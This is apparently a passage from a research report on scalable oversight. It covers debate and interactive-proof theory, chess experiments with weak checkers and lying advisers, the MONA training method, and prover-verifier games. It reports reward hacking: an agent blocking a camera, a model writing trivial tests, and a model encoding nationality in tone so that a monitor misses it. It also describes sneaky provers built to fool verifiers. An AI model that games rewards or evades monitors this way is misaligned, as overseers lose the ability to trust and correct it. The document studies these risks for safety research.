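Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from opponents who are trying to fool the checker, because a security reviewer has to consider every possible attack. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss some of the problems. Christiano accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he expected that flaws, as with the fake chip, would be easy to confirm once an AI system had pointed them out.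 When he looked at some results of a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, he found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. He also argued that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. That is enough if the AI can be deterred or retrained after a failed attempt, but not if the first successful attempt is a catastrophe.

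One reader objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. The tour problem has the same asymmetry. "This program has a flaw" resembles an NP question, because pointing to the flaw proves it, while "this program has no flaw" resembles the coNP claim that no shorter tour exists. Another reader thought that checking a plan for a hidden dangerous message also resembled a coNP problem. Deciding whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be harder still, closer to a larger class called PSPACE.

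### Proof by questioning

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Both NP and coNP lie inside it. A checker with little time can't work through such questions alone, but it may be able to settle them by questioning a stronger, untrusted system.

Suppose an AI claims that two large computer networks are wired differently, so that renaming the machines in one could never produce the other. No known type of short written proof works for every such pair. But the checker can secretly pick one network at random, shuffle its machines' names, show the AI the result and ask which network it came from. If the networks differ, a strong enough AI can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

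This is called an interactive proof. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time checker using random numbers can settle this way with a single prover of unlimited power. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP equals PSPACE. So a powerful enough prover could convince the delivery company that no shorter tour exists, even though nobody knows a short written proof.

The central step turns the claim into a sum. For example, the prover might claim that the number of shorter tours is zero, where that number is the sum of a formula over every way of setting n variables to 0 or 1. The prover first sends a low-degree polynomial that describes how the sum depends on the first variable. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, then replaces the first variable with a random number from a large range and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's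 value there. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a prover that lied in the first round almost always has to defend another false claim in the second. After n rounds every variable has a number, and the checker tests the last claim by evaluating the formula once. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds.

The theorem limits the checker's work but not the prover's. An honest prover may have to add up all billion terms, and for 24,978 places the number of terms would be vastly larger.

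A second difficulty, which matters more for overseeing AI, is that the checker needs the formula to replace a 0 or a 1 with a large random number, and human judgement has no known formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training an AI to write long legal contracts, where a passage is correct if an expert judges it to be. People can ask the expert about passages, but they can't do algebra on the expert's judgement. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. The proof that IP equals PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it does not work with every oracle.

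### Debate with unlimited debaters

Debate gets around this difficulty by adding a second AI. In Irving and colleagues' version, the two AIs take turns making short statements to the judge. In the road-closure problem, Alice, the first AI, claims that her tour can survive any ten closures. Bob, the second, names the ten closures he thinks would do the most damage. Alice produces a repaired tour, and the judge adds up its length. Nobody has to examine the other 10²³ combinations, provided Bob finds the worst one and Alice finds a repair whenever one exists.

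Each extra turn lets the judge settle a harder class of questions. With no debaters, a polynomial-time judge can settle questions in P. If one AI supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions in NP. Letting a second AI reply takes the judge one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and each further reply adds another level. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Unlike Shamir's result, this one relativises, so it still holds when the judge can consult an oracle, such as human judgement.

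One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the primes below a number with 100 binary digits. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, she must be wrong about at least one half. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a little arithmetic and test whether that number is prime. But Alice has to know the exact count at the start, and the best method the paper cites takes around 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

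The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Under those conditions, the judge's weakness doesn't limit the AI. Irving and colleagues hope that trained debaters would be about as strong as an unrestricted AI, in which case the restriction would barely weaken the AI. But they call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

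The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can settle can be settled with the judge inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20, although the theorem allows some fixed multiple of that. This matters if human attention is the scarce resource, because the amount the judge must inspect grows extremely slowly as inputs get longer. But the theorem limits only what the judge inspects, so the debaters' work could still be enormous.

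### A flaw that nobody can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater can produce an argument containing an error that neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these subclaims is false. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method finds factors of that size quickly on ordinary computers. So Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't show which subclaim is false, and Alice may not know which one it is either.

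No simple rule solves this. If Bob has to point to the false subclaim, Alice can win with a false claim, so the debate isn't sound. If Bob can win by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, he can also defeat an honest Alice, so the debate isn't complete. A judge who rejects every argument of this kind is safe but gives up the true conclusions that depend on such arguments. Christiano's "try again" helps only if Alice has another way to make her case.

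For some questions the honest side can avoid the problem. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras considered tasks with an explicit step-by-step procedure of polynomial length, in which some steps may require human judgement. In the simplest case, Alice carries out the procedure and records every step. Bob carries it out too. If Alice's answer is wrong, he points to the first step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that in debates of this kind the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited time. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues call the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

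Human judgements can vary, so the procedure may also involve randomness. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a version in which Alice states, at each step, the probability that the next bit of the record is a 1. Bob can stop the debate by disputing one of these probabilities, and the judge then samples the human answer to see who is right. The number of samples grows more slowly than the length of the computation.

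The main limitation is that somebody has to be able to carry out the whole procedure. If an argument has 99 subclaims, each of which rests on 99 more, and so on for six levels, there are about 10¹² statements at the bottom. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that doubly-efficient debate would require only one human judgement for such an argument, but that the total work would still grow with the size of the whole tree of subclaims.

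In prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice doesn't know which of her 1,000 ranges contains the factor, Bob can give each range a 99.9% chance of being free of factors, and she has no basis for correcting him.

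But an honest Alice would also struggle here. If the number really is prime, all of Bob's estimates are too low by a tenth of a percentage point, and no human judge could detect such a small error. The theorem therefore assumes that the argument is stable, so its conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. For stable arguments, an honest debater needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debate may still reach the wrong answer on a few. Bob has a winning strategy against every dishonest Alice, but it may depend on the strategy she uses.

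### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of arguments and quantifies the work needed to check them. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers are correct and support a statistical assumption, and the judge has agreed to go with the majority. If the assumption lacks a majority, her claim is false for at least 17 of those 66 papers, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she had claimed only 50 of 99, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on an argument that fragile.

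The amount of human checking needed depends on a measure of fragility called fractional block sensitivity (ρ), which is about 4 for a majority vote in which 66 of 99 votes agree, and n for an argument in which all n steps must hold. If an argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, one debate catches a false conclusion with probability of at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. With six levels, it takes about 12,000. A person judges one small claim at the end of each debate. If that takes five minutes, the work grows from about 16 hours for three levels to about 1,000 hours for six.

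Each extra level therefore multiplies the number of human judgements by four and the size of the whole argument by 99. People have to make more judgements, but they examine a smaller share of the argument. Alice also has to answer up to 297 subclaims correctly in one three-level debate, 99 at each level, including many that nobody will examine.

The same paper proves that no method can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Under that assumption, long chains of fuzzy judgement in which every step must hold can't be made easy to check. This gives some mathematical support for Christiano's concern about strategies that stay closed off, though only for arguments that nobody can restate in a more robust form. Every step must also hold in a formal logic proof, but a program can check each one without human judgement.

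Debate also relies on assumptions that a laboratory may not want to make. Chen and colleagues list three: that the two AI systems have the right incentives, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. They ask what a checker can do with a single system that might be lying. A theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that no interactive proof can handle every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, the checker has to confirm every one. So Chen and colleagues consider only oracles with a simple algebraic structure and robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. For robust computations, the checker can test a random sample of answers. They suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority among several judges, though people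 would then have to answer more questions.

### How much extra work does proving take?

An unrestricted system only has to compute an answer, while a restricted one also has to prove to the checker that the answer is right. The ratio of the restricted system's work to the unrestricted system's is the prover's overhead. When both systems reach the same answer, this overhead is the theoretical counterpart of the restriction cost. Cryptographers have studied it for decades because customers who send a computation to someone else's machine want proof that the result is right.

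The long-run burden of proving depends on how the overhead grows with T, the number of steps in the original computation. If the prover needs T² steps, the overhead is T. Proving a million-step job then takes a million times as many steps as running it, and the fraction of computing power spent on proving approaches 100% as jobs get longer. If the prover needs T log T steps, the overhead is the logarithm of T, which is about 20 for a million-step job and about 40 for a trillion-step job. If the prover needs a fixed multiple of T, the overhead doesn't grow at all. Results with a "polynomial-time prover" allow any of these growth rates.

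*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable result for robust computations. Its method relies on the laboratory's control of the machine its AI runs on. The checker can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, so the AI can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. For a fixed level of reliability and robustness, an honest AI needs time proportional to the length of the computation. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

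The method was tested on a deliberately simple task. A small image classifier, standing in for the human judge, classified a handwritten digit from random sets of six of its pixels, and each set produced one vote. The prover had to show that most of the votes were for a given digit. The table gives median results, with times as multiples of the time needed to count the votes directly.

| Number of votes | Votes the checker looked up | Checker's time | Prover's time |
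|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 16,384 | 75 | 172× | 237× |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4× | 65× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12× | 59× |

The prover's overhead falls steeply at first, because the method's fixed work is a smaller share of larger jobs, and then settles at a factor of about 60. In Leike's terms, that is a tax of almost 6,000%, but it no longer changes with the size of the job. For small jobs, the checker would do less work by counting the votes itself. Checking the proof starts to take less work than counting somewhere between 4 million and 17 million votes.

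The figure of 60 is high partly because the program had computed the votes in advance, so each took less than a billionth of a second to look up. The largest proof took 0.9 seconds. If every vote had taken a millisecond, counting 67 million of them would have taken over 18 hours, and the extra time for the proof would hardly have mattered. On the other hand, the task was easy. As Guan and colleagues say, the checker could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many votes itself. They also chose images for which the result was robust, and they didn't count the overhead of saving and restoring a large AI model.

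A second test used a proof system called Flock, which proves that a computer has correctly calculated a batch of hashes (short digital fingerprints of data). Flock's own prover took 1.23 seconds on one job and 19.8 seconds on a job sixteen times as large, so its time grew almost exactly in proportion to the job's size. The version with rewinding was about twice as fast. In both tests, once jobs were large, proving took a roughly constant multiple of the time needed for the computation itself.

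### How far the analogy goes

A constant overhead suggests that the restriction cost would level off as a fraction, but only if more capable systems differ from weaker ones mainly in running longer computations. Complexity theory describes how work grows with problem size, and it has no variable for capability. A stronger AI may also find new kinds of strategy. Christiano's programmer, who is sure that some code will be hard to maintain, isn't following a procedure that anyone has written down. If an AI has such intuitions, a proof of its computation would show that the neural network produced the recommendation, but not that the recommendation was good.

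The theorems also need an exact definition of a correct answer. In the theory of debate, human answers to the smallest questions are correct by definition, so any mistake the judges share is treated as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* shows when a conversation between a checker and a language model counts as an interactive proof, but it treats the checker as an algorithm and leaves human checkers for separate work.

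Most results about difficulty concern the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for every map would give a fast method for every NP problem. But researchers still found the shortest tour of Sweden's towns, so many strategies that look uncheckable in theory may be easy to check in practice. However, an AI that wants to mislead a checker can look for the worst case, as Alice does when she picks a number that is hard to factor.

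Finally, nobody has shown that finding is harder than checking in general. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, and implies that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially. OpenAI's method is faster than that but still slower than polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. If the result holds up, finding solutions to such problems is easier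 than most researchers thought, while checking them is as easy as before.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP. Computer programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but as of late November no mathematician was known to have checked it in full. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson responded that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought that P versus NP would still need new mathematical methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

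If P equaled NP, and the method for solving NP problems were fast enough to use, the delivery company could verify for itself that a tour was the shortest. It could also settle the road-closure question without Bob, because the checker could resolve any debate with a fixed number of turns on its own. Debates whose number of turns grows with the problem might still be beyond it. A proof that P differs from NP would rule out this scenario, but it wouldn't show how much harder finding is than checking for the problems that laboratories give their AI systems.

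## What do board games and simple training environments show?

Chess and Go come closer than complexity theory to measuring how much worse an AI does when a weaker checker has to approve its work. Every game has an exact result, and computers have gone from losing to amateurs to beating the best humans. Elo ratings also put people and programs on one scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

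The best-known move that expert checkers would have rejected comes from Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players. According to *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), people understood only after the game that the move was brilliant, and no human overseer could have predicted how good it was. But one move doesn't show how much weaker AlphaGo would have been if it had needed experts to approve each move in advance.

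### Engines with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured how much strength chess engines give up when they play in a way that a weaker partner can continue. The strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which played at about 3,050 Elo. No person has reached 2,900. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players of a chosen level. Most tests used a version that imitates players rated 1,100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the players there.

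Each side had one strong and one weak player. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decided which partner made it, and the two couldn't consult each other. A clever plan was therefore useless if the partner couldn't continue it. In the other format, hand and brain, the strong player named a type of piece and the weak player chose a move with it.

Hamade and colleagues built three agents for the strong role. The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. In the tag-team format, the expector simulates the next two turns, accounting for the fact that either teammate might make each move, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The attuned agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia shared each side. The table gives each agent's score against Leela, first when both had Maia as a partner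 and then in ordinary chess without partners.

| Strong player | Tag team | Same agent alone | Hand and brain | Same agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% | 56.5% | cannot play alone |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela when they had a weak partner and lost badly to it when they didn't. The expector's 14% score without a partner corresponds to a deficit of about 315 Elo points, so anyone who could let Leela make every move would play much worse after switching to the expector. Part of that deficit may come from the expector's shallower search, since it examined only five candidate moves and evaluated them with a fifth of Leela's search effort. But if Maia has to make half the moves, Leela is the worse choice. In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves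 lost slightly more winning probability than Leela's (1.37 percentage points per move against 1.16), but its partner's moves lost less than those of Leela's partner (3.37 points against 4.21).

How much playing strength the attuned agent gave up also depended on its training. Hamade and colleagues made another version that learned only from Leela's moves, not Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela alone, a deficit of about 95 Elo points compared with about 340 for the first version, but only 52% in the tag-team format.

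These scores don't directly measure how much performance an AI loses when restricted to checkable strategies, because Maia never approves or rejects a move. Hamade and colleagues call a strong player's actions interpretable if a weaker player can follow them up effectively. The weaker player can do that without knowing whether the actions were good. Much of the expector's success also came from setting traps for the opposing weak player. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57%.

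Hamade and colleagues tested partners at two skill levels. When the partner was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1,900, and the agents were designed for it, the expector scored 65.5% in the tag-team format, the attuned agent 53% and the tree agent 50%. The advantage of adapting to the partner shrank a little or disappeared as the partner improved. Adapting to the wrong partner could be worse than not adapting. In hand and brain, the attuned agent designed for the weaker Maia scored only 37.5% with the stronger one. In the tag-team format, the expector scored 44% with a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, that was about as strong as the weaker Maia but played in a different style. This suggests that a move one checker can follow may confuse another of equal ability.

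### What people add to an engine

Chess also has a record of people and engines working together while the engines improved. In freestyle tournaments, players could use any program they liked, and these teams became known as centaurs. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from freestyle events held between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers alone in the same years. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average size of error. The computers that did best on that second measure played with longer time limits than the centaurs, so we can't tell from Regan's figures how much the people added.

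Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that in 2008 a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute chess game. People could rule out moves that weren't worth the computer's time and choose between programs that disagreed. As engines improved, the pair had the advantage less and less often. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that choosing between engines had become worthwhile again because they worked on different principles, but that a program now made the choice.

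If Cowen is right, human involvement improved engines' play around 2008, but the benefit later faded as the engines got stronger. This is the closest thing to a trend in chess, and it runs in the direction pessimists expect. But centaurs could play engine moves they didn't understand, so the record doesn't show how much worse they would have played if limited to moves they could check.

### Advisers who may be lying

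People who check proposals also have to cope with proposers who want to mislead them. In October 2023, a LessWrong user called Zane proposed testing this with chess games in which a weak player gets advice from stronger players, some of whom are lying. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900, played a program that Zane estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. Three advisers rated around 1,500 to 1,600 discussed each move with Alex, and two of them secretly wanted him to lose.

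Alex won. He concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found this much easier than coming up with moves himself. He could tell that he was playing better than he would have alone. But at the end he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had also been lucky. The honest adviser once recommended a queen move that was a mistake, and a liar talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger that turned out to be real. The program also played so badly that the same liar never had a chance to do serious damage.

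Late in the game, Alex turned down a good move out of caution. The honest adviser had recommended a pawn advance that would have led to a simpler, winning endgame, but everyone was suspicious because it looked like a sacrifice. Alex played something else and still won easily. Against a better opponent, turning down good moves because they looked suspicious might have lost him the game.

The second game went worse. Max, who was new to chess, had three advisers rated about 1,900 on Chess.com, and again two were lying. With time running out, he captured a rook on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder, and he soon lost. He had also lost at least one move through confusion about chess notation. The advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two with him, and the honest one found it hard to justify general strategic ideas. The worse result is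 what one would expect if the larger gap in skill were responsible, but two games are too few to show that it was.

Even fairly strong players had trouble with a related test, Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023). Willis wrote a debate between two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive, about a chess position. Three readers who gave their chess ratings, one as high as 2,100, all preferred the deceptive AI's move. That choice wouldn't have hurt their position much, because Willis had picked two moves of similar strength.

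In a second position, readers could question both AIs, with Willis answering for them. A player with a rating of about 1,450 did so at length and became 75% confident in the deceptive one. The honest AI's move would have left White about two pawns ahead, while the move he chose left White about two pawns behind. He had asked the AIs about the replies he expected, but not about the one that refuted the move. Even after seeing computer analysis, he couldn't understand why the position six moves later was lost. He said he couldn't spot hidden traps in lines of play three or more moves long.

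Willis thought that asking the honest AI about its rival's claims would have revealed the disagreement, although the player would still have had to decide which AI to believe. In a formal debate, the honest AI could have raised the disagreement without being asked. But Willis concluded that arguing about long lines of moves wouldn't settle anything, and that general principles wouldn't help either, because both AIs could appeal to them equally well.

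### Checkers can learn

People can also learn to judge moves that used to baffle them. Bilalić and colleagues, in *Computers and chess masters* (2024), analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of those decisions had improved steadily over four decades. They found no distinct jump after strong programs reached home computers in the late 1990s or after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s, although they had expected faster progress at both points. Having stronger engines to learn from didn't quickly close the gap between people and engines.

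A more direct test is to teach people ideas taken from inside an engine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have, but that people can grasp it.

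So the set of checkable strategies can grow without any change to the proposer. Experts might learn to approve some moves that now look like mistakes. But the pupils were among the best players in the world, and they improved on positions chosen to illustrate particular concepts. The result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn to follow, or whether they could keep up with an engine that was improving too.

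### Approving each step in advance

MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds the restriction into training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the eventual results of its actions, so the agent can learn any plan that gets a high score, including one that nobody understands. Such a plan may work only because it exploits a fault in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. MONA instead gives each step its own reward, r = rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is what the step earns immediately and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

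For example, in one of the test environments, an agent pushes two blocks around a grid, earning 1 point when a block enters a hole and losing 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the game when it detects a block entering the hole, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can push a block in front of the camera and then score with both.

Suppose the honest route takes 5 moves and the cheating route takes 15. Honest play earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and cheating earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that maximises its total will learn to cheat. Under MONA, a first move towards the hole earns −0.01 immediately, plus 0.96 because the overseer expects the agent to finish honestly in 4 more moves, for a reward of 0.95. A first move towards the camera also earns −0.01, but it leaves the hole 6 moves away, which the overseer values at 0.94, for a reward of 0.93. The agent therefore heads for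 the hole, even if the overseer never realises that blocking the camera was possible.

In the experiment, the MONA agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents trained to look further ahead did. Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the overseer's estimates. As the noise increased, the agent itself had to plan more moves ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still did well without cheating at some planning distances. A less accurate overseer therefore makes the restricted agent perform worse, unless developers loosen the restriction and accept a greater risk of reward hacking.

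In the second environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which were easy to pass with code that didn't solve the problem. The MONA version earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests that it never saw, so the restriction helped when measured by what users want. However, the starting point was artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had instructed the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

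In the third environment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with identical figures, it warned that there was very little disposable income. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality flagged neither summary.

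The MONA version didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The restriction was meant to prevent it from reaching the higher score that the hidden signal made available. But losing a brilliant move that nobody understands would also lower the score, and the reward alone can't distinguish the two kinds of loss.

The protection also disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the decision a fixed copy of the model made based on the summary. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

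### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA will get less reward than one with ordinary training "almost by definition". They also say AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, when they were writing, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected it to become worthwhile once systems are so capable that people can no longer rely on noticing reward hacking.

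Two theorems in the MONA paper show how much the performance lost to the restriction depends on the overseer. If the overseer's estimates are what the best possible strategy would achieve, MONA finds a strategy that is just as good, so no performance is lost. If the estimates are what a human expert would achieve from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert and may do better. If the expert's ability stays fixed, the agent can improve on the expert only by choosing the best next step, while ordinary training can continue towards the best overall strategy. The loss then grows as ordinary training improves, until ordinary training reaches perfect play. Chess has such a limit, but science and business may have no comparable limit within reach.

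Farquhar and colleagues give another reason to expect the cost to rise. Each step must be small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous before the overseer judges that step. For a weak agent, a step might be a long piece of work. For a strongly superhuman one, they say keeping steps short enough "may be a strong constraint with uncertain size". An overseer can partly compensate by asking for better forecasts, for example from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But forecasters who see that a plan will score well by cheating may not mention the cheating. In the loan task, traders could notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to reward the trick.

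### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have restricted game-playing systems of different strengths to moves that a weaker player can check and measured how much playing strength each system loses. Hamade and colleagues varied the weak partner but used only one strong engine, which they mention as a limitation. Farquhar and colleagues varied the overseer's accuracy but not the agent's ability. Elo-based studies of oversight estimate how often a weaker overseer succeeds, and prover-verifier experiments measure how much accuracy language models lose, but neither measures the loss in playing strength.

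Chess would be a good place to measure this cost, because researchers can make an engine stronger or weaker by changing how many positions it searches. At each of, say, five strengths, the engine could play a copy of itself that is limited to moves a checker accepts after seeing a short explanation. The cost at that strength would be how far the restricted copy's score fell below 50%. With 1,000 games at each strength, the standard error would be at most about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Elo points. If a person spent a minute checking each of 40 moves per game, those games would take about 670 hours at each strength. A program such as Maia would therefore probably have to do most of the checking, with people rechecking a sample.

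The study would also need an engine that tries to get losing moves accepted, to show how often it fools the checker. It could then repeat the games with checkers who had learned the engine's ideas or had help from a second engine, to show whether either kind of help keeps pace as the first engine improves.

If the cost of restriction fell as chess engines got stronger, draws could be the reason. Very strong engines draw most of their games against each other, so a restricted engine could lose fewer points simply because its weaker moves no longer change the result. Go would be a useful second test, since its usual scoring rules make draws impossible and small differences in strength remain visible.

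## What do language models lose when they are trained to be checkable?

Researchers have compared a language model trained only to get answers right with a copy trained to get them right in a way that a weaker checker can follow. This comparison is still missing for chess engines. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made it in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school math word problems.

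The copy of the model rewarded only for correct final answers became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it started solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

To measure the effect on people, Kirchner's team gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. In the main test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. Most adults could probably solve these problems in a few minutes, so the time limit made the contractors weak checkers. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the model had written them before training. With solutions it wrote after training, they were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, which most need checking.

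### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by training two models against each other. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each one is to be correct. On each problem, the same prover network is randomly instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier scores highly, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. The game resembles the interactive proofs of complexity theory, except that the verifier learns how to check instead of following a fixed rule.

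Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains in both roles against this verifier, and its solutions are added to the examples for the next round. Both models return to their original state before that round, so only the examples carry over.

The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and the answer key. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, −1 and −2 relative to their average. If the solution scored 2 is correct, the prover gains 2 points. If the solution scored 1 is wrong, it loses 1 point. It also loses a point for each of the other two, even if they are correct. The sneaky prover's rewards work the same way, except that it gains points for convincing solutions that are wrong and loses them for convincing ones that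 are right.

Training therefore discourages correct solutions that the verifier scores low, which may be one reason the model loses accuracy. Kirchner's team also tried a reward that always ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in the helpful role, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise a style instead of detecting mistakes.

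The sneaky prover's mistakes generally became harder to spot over the rounds. One early problem asked how much of Alex's lemonade was left after he sold 60% of 120 glasses, and the prover's solution rambled about pressure from his relatives. A later problem asked what two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet if a gallon of paint cost $50 and covered 400 square feet. The prover's solution set out every step neatly but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75.

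The verifier also improved, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool it. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. However, the helpful prover was still less accurate than the copy trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the two accuracies as 60% and 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the copy's correct answers.

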